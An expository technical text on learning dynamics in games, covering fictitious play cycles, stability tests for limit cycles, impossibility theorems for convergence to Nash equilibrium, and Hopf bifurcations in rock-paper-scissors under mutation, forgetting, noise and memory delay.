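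### Why the average converges on a cycle of four steps

With two actions per player, the leads the players build up during a lap cancel exactly. In the example game, X chooses top or bottom, Y chooses left or right, and each cell gives X's payoff and then Y's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 2, 0 |

Let play begin at top-left, with X's two scores equal and Y's score for right 12 points behind left.

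- At top-left, right gains 1 point per round on left, so Y switches after 12 rounds. By then X's top is 48 points ahead of bottom.
- At top-right, bottom gains 2 points per round on top, so X switches after 24 rounds. By then Y's right is 24 points ahead of left.
- At bottom-right, left gains 3 points per round on right, so Y switches after 8 rounds. By then X's bottom is 16 points ahead of top.
- At bottom-left, top gains 4 points per round on bottom, so X switches after 4 rounds. By then Y's right is 12 points behind left, as it was at the start.

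This lap and every later one take 48 rounds. In each lap, X plays top in 36 rounds and Y plays left in 16, and these shares of 3/4 and 1/3 are exactly the equilibrium probabilities. The shares must equal these probabilities when the leads return to their starting values, for the same reason as on the closed orbits of the replicator equation. Since the laps do not get longer, each new lap makes up a smaller part of the history, and the running average converges.

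*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) recounts two results that link convergence to four-step cycles. Berger proved in 2005 that fictitious play converges whenever one of the two players has only two actions, because almost every path ends in either a pure equilibrium or a four-step cycle. Krishna and Sjöström proved in 1998 that in a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium, average play doesn't converge if play repeats a sequence of more than four steps.

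### A test for stable cycles

Biggar and Papadimitriou show which repeating sequences of play attract learners under the replicator equation and best-response dynamics. Best-response dynamics is a continuous-time version of fictitious play in which each player's average strategy moves towards the current best response.

The nodes of the preference graph are the combinations of pure actions. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player can gain by making that change, and its weight is the size of the gain. For rock-paper-scissors, the graph has nine nodes, six for the decisive outcomes and three for the ties. Under best-response dynamics, play moves between nodes only along arrows, so every repeating sequence of play is a closed walk in the graph.

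Between two switches, every score changes at a constant rate. The scores at one switch are therefore a linear function of the scores at the switch before, and a matrix can express this function. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows of a cycle gives a single matrix that maps the scores at the start of one lap to the scores at the start of the next. The cycle is stable if this matrix passes two checks:

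1. One eigenvalue is real and larger in absolute value than all the others.
2. Scores that start along its eigenvector make the players follow the cycle in the right order and spend some time at every step.

If one eigenvalue is dominant, nearby paths all settle into the same proportions. This eigenvalue must be greater than 1, because best-response dynamics, like the replicator equation, preserve volume in the space of scores.

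The four-step cycle above fails the test because its scores return exactly to where they started, so the matrix leaves every starting point unchanged and no eigenvalue dominates. Play follows the cycle forever, but on neutral orbits like those of zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

In Shapley's cycle, the last three run lengths determine all the leads. If these lengths are (a, b, c), latest first, they become (a + c, a, b) after one switch. The matrix for this step has the eigenvalue 1.466 and a complex pair with absolute value 0.826. The absolute values of the three eigenvalues multiply to 1, as they must if the motion preserves volume. A full lap has six steps, so its eigenvalues are the sixth powers of these, 9.9 and a pair with absolute value 0.32. Any deviation from the regular pattern, measured relative to the length of the runs, therefore shrinks to about 3% of its size in each lap.

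The same calculation works for other payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. Counting the points as before shows that the run lengths on the six-step cycle grow by a factor θ that solves

(w + l)θ³ = wθ² − lθ + (w + l)

At θ = 1, the left side minus the right side is l − w. This is negative when w > l, so the equation then has a solution above 1. The other two eigenvalues then have absolute values below 1, and the cycle is stable. With w = 1.2 and l = 1, θ is 1.037, so each run is 3.7% longer than the last and each lap takes 24% longer than the one before. With w = l, the solution is 1, the runs do not grow geometrically, and the average converges, as Robinson's theorem implies.

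Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a cycle with no arrows leading out of it attracts learners under the replicator equation, whatever the weights of its arrows. Play can only switch along arrows, so it cannot leave such a cycle. If the cycle has more than four steps, the leads also grow without limit and the cycle passes the eigenvalue test. In rock-paper-scissors, the theorem applies when a tie has a lower payoff than a loss, because a losing player then gains nothing by moving to a tie. When a loss is worse than a tie, arrows lead out of the six-step cycle to the ties and the theorem does not apply, but the eigenvalue test shows that the cycle is still stable as long as w > l.

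Jordan's game, published in 1993, is another example. Three players sit in a circle, each with two actions, and a player earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal probabilities. In each of the six outcomes where the players do not all choose the same action, exactly one player wants to switch, and these switches lead through all six in an endless cycle. After a player switches, the new action builds a lead over two runs (the periods between switches) and loses it during the third, so each run is as long as the previous two together. Run lengths therefore grow by a factor of 1.618, the golden ratio, and the frequency of each action swings between 19% and 81%.

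Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation. When the scores are far apart, softmax puts almost all the probability on the top action, so the two dynamics differ only briefly around each switch, and this difference becomes negligible as the runs grow longer. Replicator learners therefore approach a heteroclinic cycle through the same combinations of pure actions, and each stay is eventually longer than the last by the same factor θ. This fits the simulations by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, in which two learners approached a heteroclinic cycle when wins outweighed losses.

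The test runs in time polynomial in the length of the cycle and the size of the game, but it needs a candidate cycle as input. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open whether one can efficiently find a stable cycle or show that a game has none. Their test does not cover chaotic play.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Particular learning rules fail to converge to equilibrium in Shapley's and Jordan's games. Two later theorems show, under different assumptions, that no learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game.

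Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled rules, in which a player's adjustment may depend on the player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies but not on the other players' payoffs. Softmax learning, the replicator equation and fictitious play are all uncoupled. The theorem concerns smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time and requires the equilibrium to be stable in the strong sense that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges in every game of a family that includes Jordan's game and all games with nearly the same payoffs, even though every game used in the proof has only one equilibrium.

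Their proof varies one payoff in Jordan's game:

1. Let player 3 earn a instead of 1 for choosing the first action when player 1 chooses the second. At equilibrium, player 1 must make player 3 indifferent, which means playing the first action with probability a/(1 + a). If a rises from 1 to 1.1, this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.524. The other two players still choose each action half of the time.
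2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled rule therefore moves player 1 in the same way in both.
3. In the changed game, player 1 must stay at 0.524 when the others are at one half, because that is the equilibrium. Player 1 must then stay at 0.524 in Jordan's original game too. The same holds for every other probability near one half.
4. So player 1 does not react to small deviations of their own from equilibrium, and neither do the other two players. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium therefore sum to zero, and their real parts cannot all be negative.

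The obstacle is that a player's equilibrium strategy depends on payoffs that the player does not know. The proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs. Uncoupled rules can still converge in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player's payoffs determine the opponent's. They can also converge to correlated equilibria, a weaker solution in which a shared signal may coordinate the players.

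Memory and randomness help as well. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one if the game has one. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) reviews results showing that some rules with additional internal state converge locally to a given isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, but that no single rule of this type works in every game. According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), the number of rounds an uncoupled rule needs to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

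Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the uncoupled condition, so their theorem covers even players who know the entire game. They considered every continuous, deterministic rule, in continuous or discrete time, that stays put at each equilibrium. They counted such a rule as convergent if some continuous function V decreases along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. They proved that, for a particular two-player game with three actions each, no rule is convergent in this sense.

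The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of strategies. If a convergent rule existed, every path would lead down to the loop, where V is lowest. The loop would then attract the entire strategy space, which is possible only if a thin region around the loop has the same basic topology as the whole space. Since the region around the loop has a hole in the middle and the strategy space does not, no convergent rule exists for this game.

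This proof needs a degenerate game, in which exact ties between payoffs produce a continuum of equilibria. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it. For every non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it, slowing down near any equilibrium. The theorem also does not apply to random rules. Repeatedly jumping to a random strategy will eventually bring the players close to equilibrium, although it may take exponentially long.

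The paper's 2022 preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, extends the result to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it covers approximation errors up to about 0.09. The extension holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence of payoffs. But it uses the stronger requirement that every approximate equilibrium be a resting point.

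Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium takes the players there from every starting point, even in the degenerate game. This rule fails only the requirement that V be equal across connected equilibria. However, someone must compute the equilibrium first, which is hard in general. Biggar et al. conjecture that no rule whose steps are easy to compute can converge in every game unless finding an equilibrium is easy. The conjecture remains open, and they show that the usual method for proving such statements, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to work.

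### The cycle as a failure and as a prediction

A cycle is a failure for someone who wants to compute an equilibrium, but it can also be seen as a failure of the model of learning. Fictitious players assume that their opponent draws every move from the same fixed probabilities, but in Shapley's game the opponent follows a regular pattern. In each run, one player loses every round, and each losing streak is 47% longer than the last. A player who recognized the pattern could predict the opponent's next move and win every round, while a player at equilibrium wins only a third of the time. It's hard to believe that people would keep losing like this for thousands of rounds.

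The opposite view is that the cycle is the right prediction, because learners approach it and move away from the equilibrium. In 1995, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer extended Shapley's analysis to the replicator equation and, citing Gilboa and Matsui, called the Shapley polygon "a much better candidate" for the solution of the game.

In 2009, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins turned this idea into a numerical prediction for players who give recent rounds more weight (λ > 0 with infinite β). Forgetting stops the runs from growing. In Shapley's game, each run then lasts about ln(1.466)/λ rounds when λ is small, so at λ = 0.01 a run takes 38 rounds and a lap 229. Play still cycles, but its long-run average converges to a single point, the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP). In symmetric games like Shapley's, the TASP has the same frequencies as the equilibrium, one third for each action, and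 only the absence of ties in the cycle distinguishes them. In other games the TASP differs from the equilibrium, so laboratory experiments can test the two predictions against each other.

Forgetting also stops losing streaks from lengthening, which answers part of the objection about them. But a regular cycle is still easy to exploit, so the TASP is a prediction about players who adapt to past play without anticipating the opponent's next move.

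Players may also do better on the cycle than at equilibrium. In Shapley's game, someone wins every round of the cycle, so the two players together earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium. In Jordan's game, two of the three players win at every step, for a total of 2 instead of 1.5. Kleinberg, Ligett, Piliouras and Tardos showed in 2011 that in a family of games like Jordan's, replicator learners converge to the six-step cycle and can earn arbitrarily more there than at equilibrium. In such games, making the learners converge to equilibrium would leave them worse off. No such gain is possible in zero-sum games, where the players' total payoff is always the same.

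The cycle may not even use the same strategies as the equilibrium. *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) presents a four-strategy game in which best-response dynamics can end up cycling among three of the strategies. The dynamics can eliminate every strategy used in a correlated equilibrium. Since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium would then not even predict which strategies the players use.

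## How a Hopf bifurcation produces a stable limit cycle

A stable limit cycle has its own size and period, whereas neutral orbits keep the size set by the starting point and each circuit of a heteroclinic cycle takes longer than the last. For rock-paper-scissors to have a stable limit cycle, one effect must push play away from the equilibrium near the centre of the strategy simplex, and another must pull it back near the edge. Losses that outweigh wins (l > w) provide the push. The pull has to come from an effect that the replicator equation leaves out, such as mutation or memory loss.

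### Why the replicator equation has no limit cycle

Let r be the distance between the strategy x and the centre, so that r² = (x₁ − 1/3)² + (x₂ − 1/3)² + (x₃ − 1/3)². It is 0 at the centre, 0.41 at the midpoint of an edge and 0.82 at a corner. For identical learners, the earlier formula for the distance measure H becomes

dH/dt = (3/2)β(l − w)r²

On a limit cycle, H must return to the same value after every lap, so it has to rise in some places and fall in others. But when w and l differ, the right-hand side has the same sign everywhere, so no path can close. At w = l every path closes, so none is isolated, as a limit cycle must be. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, traces this result to Zeeman's 1980 work.

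This is unusual. A Hopf bifurcation occurs when a change in a parameter moves the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues through zero, and it normally creates a limit cycle. Close to the equilibrium, and averaged over one turn, the distance from it changes at roughly the rate

dr/dt = a·r + c·r³

Here a is the real part of the eigenvalues, and c is the first Lyapunov coefficient, which is different from the Lyapunov exponents used to measure chaos. Very close to the equilibrium, r³ is negligible, so r grows if a is positive and shrinks if a is negative. If a is positive and c is negative, r grows until the two terms cancel at r = √(a/|c|), the radius of a stable limit cycle. For example, the radius is 0.2 when a = 0.01 and c = −0.25. Making a four times as large doubles the radius.

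In the replicator equation, c and all the higher-order terms are zero at w = l, so the Hopf bifurcation is called degenerate. Near w = l, the dynamics barely move the learners toward or away from the equilibrium, so even a very weak additional effect can determine what they do.

Kuperman has a formula that makes such effects easy to compare. Suppose that an extra term gᵢ adds to the growth rate of each action. In the zero-sum game, H then changes at the rate Σ(3xᵢ − 1)gᵢ, and if w and l differ, the term from the payoffs comes on top:

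dH/dt = (3/2)β(l − w)r² + Σ(3xᵢ − 1)gᵢ

The sum weights an action negatively if its probability is below one third and positively if it is above, so an effect that helps rare actions more than common ones pulls play towards the centre.

### Mutation

Mobilia added mutation to the replicator equation. Every individual switches to each of the other two strategies at a constant rate ν. With time scaled so that β = 1, the equation becomes

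dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) + ν(1 − 3xᵢ)

Dividing by xᵢ shows that mutation amounts to an extra growth term gᵢ = ν/xᵢ, which is largest for the rarest strategy. So

dH/dt = (3/2)(l − w)r² − ν(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ − 9)

The bracket is zero at the centre, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit towards the edges. Near the centre it is about 27r². The push and the pull therefore balance there when (3/2)(l − w) = 27ν, which gives the threshold

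ν = (l − w)/18

Above this rate, the population spirals into the centre. Below it, the centre is unstable, but mutation still pushes the population back from the edges, and the first Lyapunov coefficient is negative, so the population settles on a stable cycle. Near the threshold νc, the squared radius of this cycle is about (1/3)(1 − ν/νc).

Mobilia's main example has w = 1 and l = 1.225, which puts the threshold at 0.0125.

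- At ν = 0.02, the oscillations die out.
- At ν = 0.01, each strategy's share oscillates steadily around one third with a period of about 10. The formula gives a swing of about 0.21 to either side.
- At ν = 0.001, the shares oscillate regularly between values close to 0 and 1.
- At ν = 0, the population follows the heteroclinic cycle.

The pattern of mutation can be much less regular than this. Toupo and Strogatz allowed mutation along only some of the six possible paths between strategies. If the centre remains an equilibrium, the threshold is (l − w) divided by three times the number of allowed paths, because the two eigenvalues add up to (l − w)/3 without mutation and each path subtracts ν from this sum. With mutation only between rock and paper, in both directions, the threshold is (l − w)/6.

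If mutation runs only from one strategy to one other, the equilibrium moves off the centre, and the threshold is about (l − w)/3 for small differences between l and w. The threshold is exactly the same whether rock mutates to paper, the direction in which the game cycles, or paper mutates to rock, the opposite direction. Toupo and Strogatz could not explain why.

In all the mutation patterns analysed, stable cycles exist arbitrarily close to the zero-sum game without mutation. Making losses slightly larger than wins and adding an even smaller mutation rate is enough to turn the neutral orbits into a limit cycle. The analysis did not prove this for every possible pattern.

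In Mobilia's equation, existing individuals switch strategy. In the other common version, mutation happens when an individual reproduces, so successful strategies produce more mutants. Pais, Caicedo-Núñez and Leonard proved in *Hopf Bifurcations and Limit Cycles in Evolutionary Network Dynamics* that this version also has Hopf bifurcations and stable limit cycles, for three or more strategies whose payoffs follow a cyclic pattern. In one of their examples, each strategy earns 1 against itself, 0.2 against one of the others and 0 against the third. The best reply to any strategy is to copy it, so this is not cyclic dominance as defined here. At mutation rates below 0.212, one strategy dominates the population permanently. Between 0.212 and 0.3, the dominant strategy changes in an endless cycle, and above 0.3 the population settles on an equal mixture.

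### Memory loss

Memory loss plays a similar role for learners. In the smooth version of the learning rule, it amounts to an extra growth term gᵢ = −λ ln xᵢ, which is also largest for the rarest action. For identical learners,

dH/dt = (3/2)β(l − w)r² − 3λ Σ(xᵢ − 1/3)·ln(3xᵢ)

Each term in the sum is positive or zero, because xᵢ − 1/3 and ln(3xᵢ) always have the same sign. Near the centre, ln(3xᵢ) is about 3(xᵢ − 1/3), so the sum is about 3r². The push and the pull then balance when (3/2)β(l − w) = 9λ, or

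λ/β = (l − w)/6

This agrees with the eigenvalues, whose real part is β(l − w)/6 without forgetting and β(l − w)/6 − λ with it. The centre is stable if λ is above the threshold, and a closed orbit must exist if λ is below it. Showing that the orbit exists takes three steps.

1. Near the centre, H rises. Learners who start there move outwards and cannot return.
2. Near the edge, H falls. The push is never more than β(l − w), because r² is at most 2/3, while the pull grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Learners therefore stay inside a ring around the centre.
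3. The ring contains no rest points. At a rest point, forgetting and payoffs cancel, so a more common action must also earn more. Suppose rock is the most common action. If scissors are the rarest, paper earns more than rock, although it is less common than rock. If paper is the rarest, it earns more than scissors, although it is less common than scissors. Both cases are contradictions, and the same reasoning applies if paper or scissors are the most common. The only exception is the centre, where all three are equal.

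By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in a plane that stays forever in a bounded region without rest points must approach a closed orbit. The region may contain more than one such orbit.

The size of the cycle follows from the balance over a whole lap. When l is close to w, learners move along nearly closed loops. Expanding the logarithm to higher order and averaging over one loop gives

average dH/dt ≈ 9(λc − λ)r² − (27/4)λr⁴

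where λc is the threshold. The average is zero when

r² = (4/3)(λc − λ)/λ

A full calculation of the first Lyapunov coefficient gives −(3/4)λc, which confirms this result near the threshold and extends it to larger differences between l and w.

For example, w = 1 and l = 1.6 give a threshold of λ/β = 0.1. At λ/β = 0.097, the squared radius is 0.041, and each probability swings about 0.17 above and below one third. One lap takes about 8.4/β updates, or 840 at β = 0.01. Learners approach the cycle slowly because a small deviation from it takes about 20 laps to shrink to 37% of its original size.

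Memory loss only 3% below the threshold therefore produces a cycle that reaches halfway to the edges. With mutation, the same 3% shortfall would produce a swing of 0.08. Forgetting lets learners move further out before it stops them because its pull grows only with the logarithm of the smallest probability, whereas the pull from mutation grows with the inverse of that probability.

#### Long memory

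When λ is far below the threshold, the cycle runs close to the edge of the simplex, and the heteroclinic cycle is a better starting point for calculating it. Forgetting keeps the scores from drifting apart indefinitely, so the stays near the corners stop growing. While play stays near the rock corner, scissors becomes rarer at the proportional rate βl, but forgetting slows its decline. Paper recovers at the rate βw, and forgetting speeds its recovery. Solving the equations for scissors and paper shows that the length of each stay approaches ln(l/w)/λ updates, and that the rarest action's probability falls to about exp(−β(l − w)/λ).

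The payoffs below are w = 1 and l = 1.2 with β = 0.1, for which the smooth threshold is λ = 0.0033.

| Memory loss λ | Updates per stay | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 182 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.0005 | 365 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0 | grows by 20% each time | falls towards zero |

The length of a stay follows the same formula as for forgetful players in Shapley's game, with l/w in place of 1.466. Halving λ doubles the length of each stay, but halving a small mutation rate adds only ln(2)/w units of time, because mutation constantly replenishes the rare strategies.

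#### Separate steps and separate learners

The actual learning rule updates in discrete steps, which also push learners outwards and so raise the threshold. With w = 1 and l = 1.6, the threshold is 0.00103 instead of 0.00100 at β = 0.01, and 0.0128 instead of 0.0100 at β = 0.1. The example above is so close to the threshold that even the small shift at β = 0.01 roughly doubles its distance from it, so the learners would circle further out than the smooth equation predicts.

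In the zero-sum game (w = l), only the finite steps push learners outward. Even if forgetting is too weak to stop the outward spiral, it keeps every score below the largest payoff divided by λ, so learners can't reach the edge. A lasting cycle is therefore possible even in this game.

If two learners have different strategies, forgetting also affects the gap between them. Near the centre, the real part of the eigenvalues is β(l − w)/6 − λ for the sum of the two players' deviations and −β(l − w)/6 − λ for the gap. When l > w, the gap shrinks, so the learners' strategies converge and the threshold is the same as for one population. When w > l, the gap grows unless λ exceeds β(w − l)/6. With w = 1.2, l = 1 and β = 0.1, one population settles at the centre at any λ, but two learners settle there only if λ is above 0.0033. Below that, their strategies drift apart and keep changing.

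#### Logit dynamics

Economists often use a related model called logit dynamics, in which players switch to a softmax response to current payoffs instead of building up scores. The equation is dxᵢ/dt = softmax(ηu)ᵢ − xᵢ, where η is the sensitivity of the response. Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, showed that this model can have non-degenerate Hopf bifurcations and stable limit cycles with only three strategies. It can also have several mixed equilibria that appear and disappear as η changes, which the replicator equation rules out. Their earlier working paper, *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (2010), also covers four strategies and finds chaos there.

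Logit dynamics have the same rest points as learning with memory loss if η = β/λ, and in rock-paper-scissors they have the same threshold, η = 6/(l − w). The first Lyapunov coefficient is again negative whenever l > w, but the cycles are much smaller. With w = 1, l = 1.6 and η = 1/0.097, the probabilities swing by about 0.02, compared with 0.17 for learners with memory loss. Logit players react to current payoffs with the full strength of η, so the softmax function flattens out at much smaller deviations.

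### Gradual and sudden onset

In the examples so far, c is negative and the bifurcation is supercritical. The cycle starts with zero radius and grows as the parameter moves past the threshold. If the parameter moves back, the cycle shrinks and disappears at the same threshold.

If c is positive, the bifurcation is subcritical. The cycle then exists on the other side of the threshold, where a is negative, and has radius r = √(|a|/c). It is unstable, so learners inside it spiral in to the equilibrium and learners outside it move away. As the parameter approaches the threshold, the cycle shrinks around the equilibrium, and smaller and smaller disturbances can dislodge the learners. Past the threshold, they leave the equilibrium and may end up on a large cycle further out or at the edge of the simplex.

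Kuperman's model of rock-paper-scissors can have either kind of onset. It describes three competing types of organism, and in addition to its payoff, each type grows at a rate that depends on its own share x of the population:

g(x) = x(1 − x)/(x + h)

The factor x/(x + h) is the chance of finding a mate, which is low for a rare type, and the factor 1 − x describes crowding among individuals of the same type. The constant h is the share at which the chance of finding a mate is one half. If h is below 1/3, g falls as x rises past one third, so common types grow more slowly and the effect pulls the population towards the centre. If h is above 1/3, g rises there and the effect pushes outwards. The centre loses its stability when

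w − l = 2(3h − 1)/(1 + 3h)²

Kuperman calculated the first Lyapunov coefficient exactly and found that its sign depends only on 2 − 3h. The Hopf bifurcation is subcritical if h < 2/3 and supercritical if h > 2/3.

If the payoffs add up to 2 and wins are slightly larger than losses, the population would always settle at the centre without the extra term.

- With w = 1.12 and l = 0.88, the threshold is h = 0.78. As h rises past it, a small cycle appears and grows gradually.
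- With w = 1.05 and l = 0.95, the threshold is h = 0.42. As h rises past it, the population jumps from the equilibrium to an oscillation that is already large. If h then falls again, the oscillation continues until h is a little below 0.3, where the stable cycle meets the unstable one and both disappear. Between these two values of h, the population may rest or oscillate, depending on its history.

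In the zero-sum game at h = 0.25, populations that start inside the unstable cycle go to the centre, while those that start outside it go to the heteroclinic cycle, where each type in turn almost dies out.

Kuperman found some of these results by numerical search, including the meeting point of the two cycles, and did not prove that the cycles are unique. The model also assumes that the total population is fixed and that each type has its own mates and its own living space. That is plausible for strains of bacteria but less so for different behaviours within one species. When the total population can vary, the centre no longer becomes unstable in this way.

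Griffin and Wu (2023), in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, found a subcritical bifurcation when payoffs depend on meetings among three players instead of two. The resulting limit cycle is unstable, so learners would never settle on it, but it marks how far they can be pushed from the equilibrium and still return to it.

A stable cycle may exist for only a narrow range of parameters. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) examines three competing species with unequal growth rates. In one example, a stable limit cycle appears at the centre when the strength of competition passes 2.24. At 2.38, the heteroclinic cycle becomes attracting and replaces the limit cycle. A modeller who tried only 2.2 and 2.4 would see coexistence turn directly into near-extinctions and miss the limit cycle.

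### Random payoffs

Randomness in the payoffs can also produce the inward pull. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) studied a large population whose payoffs change at random in every generation for everyone at once, whereas sampling noise differs from player to player. In each generation of their model, one individual is chosen to reproduce, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff, and its offspring replaces another individual.

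The fluctuations have a net effect even though they average to zero. Suppose that 80% of a population play A and the rest play B, and that in a typical generation A's payoff, scaled by the strength of selection, is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than B's. The parent then plays A with probability 0.916 when A's payoff is higher and 0.595 when it is lower. The average is 0.756, which is less than 0.8, so A becomes less common even though it earns the same as B on average. If 20% played A, its share would grow by the same amount. With two strategies, this kind of noise always favours the rarer one.

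Wang and colleagues derived a replicator equation with an additional term for this effect. In rock-paper-scissors, they let the fluctuations be proportional to the average payoffs, with a strength k. The extra term leaves the eigenvalues at the centre unchanged, so the centre still becomes unstable exactly when l exceeds w. However, the first Lyapunov coefficient is now

−(1/2)·k²l²

times the strength of selection. Without noise, it is zero and the bifurcation is degenerate. With any noise at all, it is negative, and a stable limit cycle appears when l > w.

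The coefficient implies a squared radius of about 2(l − w)/(3k²l²) near the threshold. With w = 1 and l = 1.05, each strategy's share swings by about 0.14 at k = 1 and by 0.07 at k = 2, so stronger noise makes the cycle smaller. For these payoffs, when k is below 2.4, the cycle attracts every population that starts away from the equilibrium with all three strategies present. Stronger noise creates three more stable states, each a mixture of only two strategies, and the outcome depends on the starting point.

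The noise has to be large to have this effect. In the model, k = 1 at a selection strength of 0.1 means that payoffs have a standard deviation of about three times their average size. The effect also depends on how individuals copy each other. If two individuals are compared at a time and one may adopt the other's strategy, random payoffs do not change the dynamics.

*Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) applies the same method to a game with two strategies and a shared resource. Cooperators restore the resource and defectors deplete it. Defectors get the higher payoff when the resource is plentiful, and cooperators do when it is scarce, so the mix of strategies and the resource level can cycle, much as strategies do in rock-paper-scissors. The noise affects how much of the resource is available at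 any moment.

In this game, the noise changes the eigenvalues. It makes the equilibrium stable for payoffs that would give neutral orbits without noise. For payoffs that would give a heteroclinic cycle, the equilibrium becomes stable once the noise is strong enough, and how this happens depends on how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors use it up.

| Restoration rate | Noise needed for a stable equilibrium | Type of bifurcation | Just below that noise level |
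|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | subcritical | heteroclinic cycle |
| 2 | 0.75 | supercritical | stable limit cycle |

At a restoration rate of 2, the limit cycle expands rapidly as the noise weakens and eventually merges with the heteroclinic cycle. In simulations of 40,000 individuals by Chen and colleagues, stronger noise always made the oscillations smaller, but random births and deaths blurred limit cycles and heteroclinic cycles too much to tell them apart.

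## How long memory and delay create cycles

In a cyclic game, old information pushes play away from the equilibrium, as losses that outweigh wins do, and it can do so even when w = l. This happens because agents respond to what their opponents did some time ago, and the population has changed since then.

### Agents who remember their last m encounters

Burridge (2018), in *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, modelled a group of agents who meet in random pairs, on average once per unit of time. After every encounter, each agent does three things:

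1. It adds the opponent's move to its memory, which holds the last m moves, and forgets the oldest one.
2. It works out which action would earn the most against the mix of moves in its memory.
3. It shifts a fraction ε of its own strategy to that action. For example, if paper is best and ε is 0.01, the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (0.495, 0.307, 0.198).

Burridge's agents update after every encounter, unlike learners under the batch rule, so each observed move influences m updates in a row. The moves in an agent's memory are on average about m/2 time units old.

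A longer memory makes agents' estimates more accurate but their information older. The combined effect depends on how the whole population responds to a small imbalance.

### How individual errors average out

A single agent's response is all or nothing. If its sample contains more scissors than paper, it may shift towards rock even if its opponents play every action equally often. In a large population, agents draw separate samples and so make different mistakes. The population's average response then depends only on the proportion of agents whose samples favour each action, which changes smoothly with how often opponents actually play each action.

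Let x̄ be the population's average strategy over the last m time units. When wins and losses both pay 1, Burridge's calculation implies that, near the centre, the proportion of agents who find rock best is about

1/3 + k(x̄₃ − x̄₂), with k = (3/4)√(m/π)

Here x̄₃ − x̄₂ is the lead of scissors over paper and equals rock's average payoff. The slope k grows as √m because random errors in a sample shrink as 1/√m, so agents with longer memories detect a given imbalance more reliably.

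Suppose scissors lead paper by two percentage points and rock is at one third. With perfect information, every agent would choose rock. With m = 100, about 42% would, and with m = 25, about 38%. Near the centre, the population with m = 100 behaves like logit players with sensitivity η = 12.7, although no agent uses a softmax formula.

Two learners who play only each other have no population over which to average their errors, so their strategies keep fluctuating at random.

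### The delay equation and its threshold

In a very large population, the random errors disappear and the average strategy follows a deterministic equation. For rock, it is

dx₁/dt = ε[P₁(x̄) − x₁]

where P₁ is the proportion of agents who find rock best. The equations for paper and scissors have the same form. This resembles logit dynamics, except that the response depends on the average over the past m time units instead of the current strategy.

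The threshold for cycling follows from a geometric argument. Suppose the population is at a small distance r from the centre. In each unit of time, the agents replace a fraction ε of their strategies, which reduces the distance by εr. They also add ε times their new response, which has size g·r, where g = √3·k, or about 0.73√m.

If the information were current, the response would point at right angles to the line from the centre to the population's position. It would only turn the population around the centre, at εg radians per unit of time, and the population would spiral inwards. But the information is about m/2 old, and the population has since turned by an angle of εgm/2. The response therefore points partly outwards, which increases the distance from the centre at a rate of about εgr × εgm/2.

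The inward and outward effects cancel when εg²m/2 = 1. Substituting g² = 27m/(16π) gives Burridge's threshold:

εm² = 32π/27 ≈ 3.72

Below this value, the population returns to the equilibrium. Above it, a Hopf bifurcation makes the equilibrium unstable, and play settles on a stable limit cycle. The cycle stays bounded because the response stops growing far from the equilibrium, where nearly all agents already agree on the best action.

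The threshold depends on m² because a longer memory makes the information older, which contributes one factor of m, and the response steeper, which contributes the other through g². The steepness g is squared because a steeper response both turns the population faster and strengthens the push.

At the threshold, one lap takes

T = (3/4)√(3πm³)

| Memory length m | Critical ε | Time per lap | Memory as a share of one lap |
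|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0060 | 288 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00037 | 2,302 | 4.3% |
| 400 | 0.000023 | 18,420 | 2.2% |

For m = 100, Burridge found a period of 2,347 numerically, within 2% of the formula. The information is on average only 50 time units old, about 2% of the period, yet this delay is enough to sustain a cycle. The agents also adjust very slowly. At ε = 0.00037, the weight of an agent's old strategy takes about 2,700 encounters to fall to 37%.

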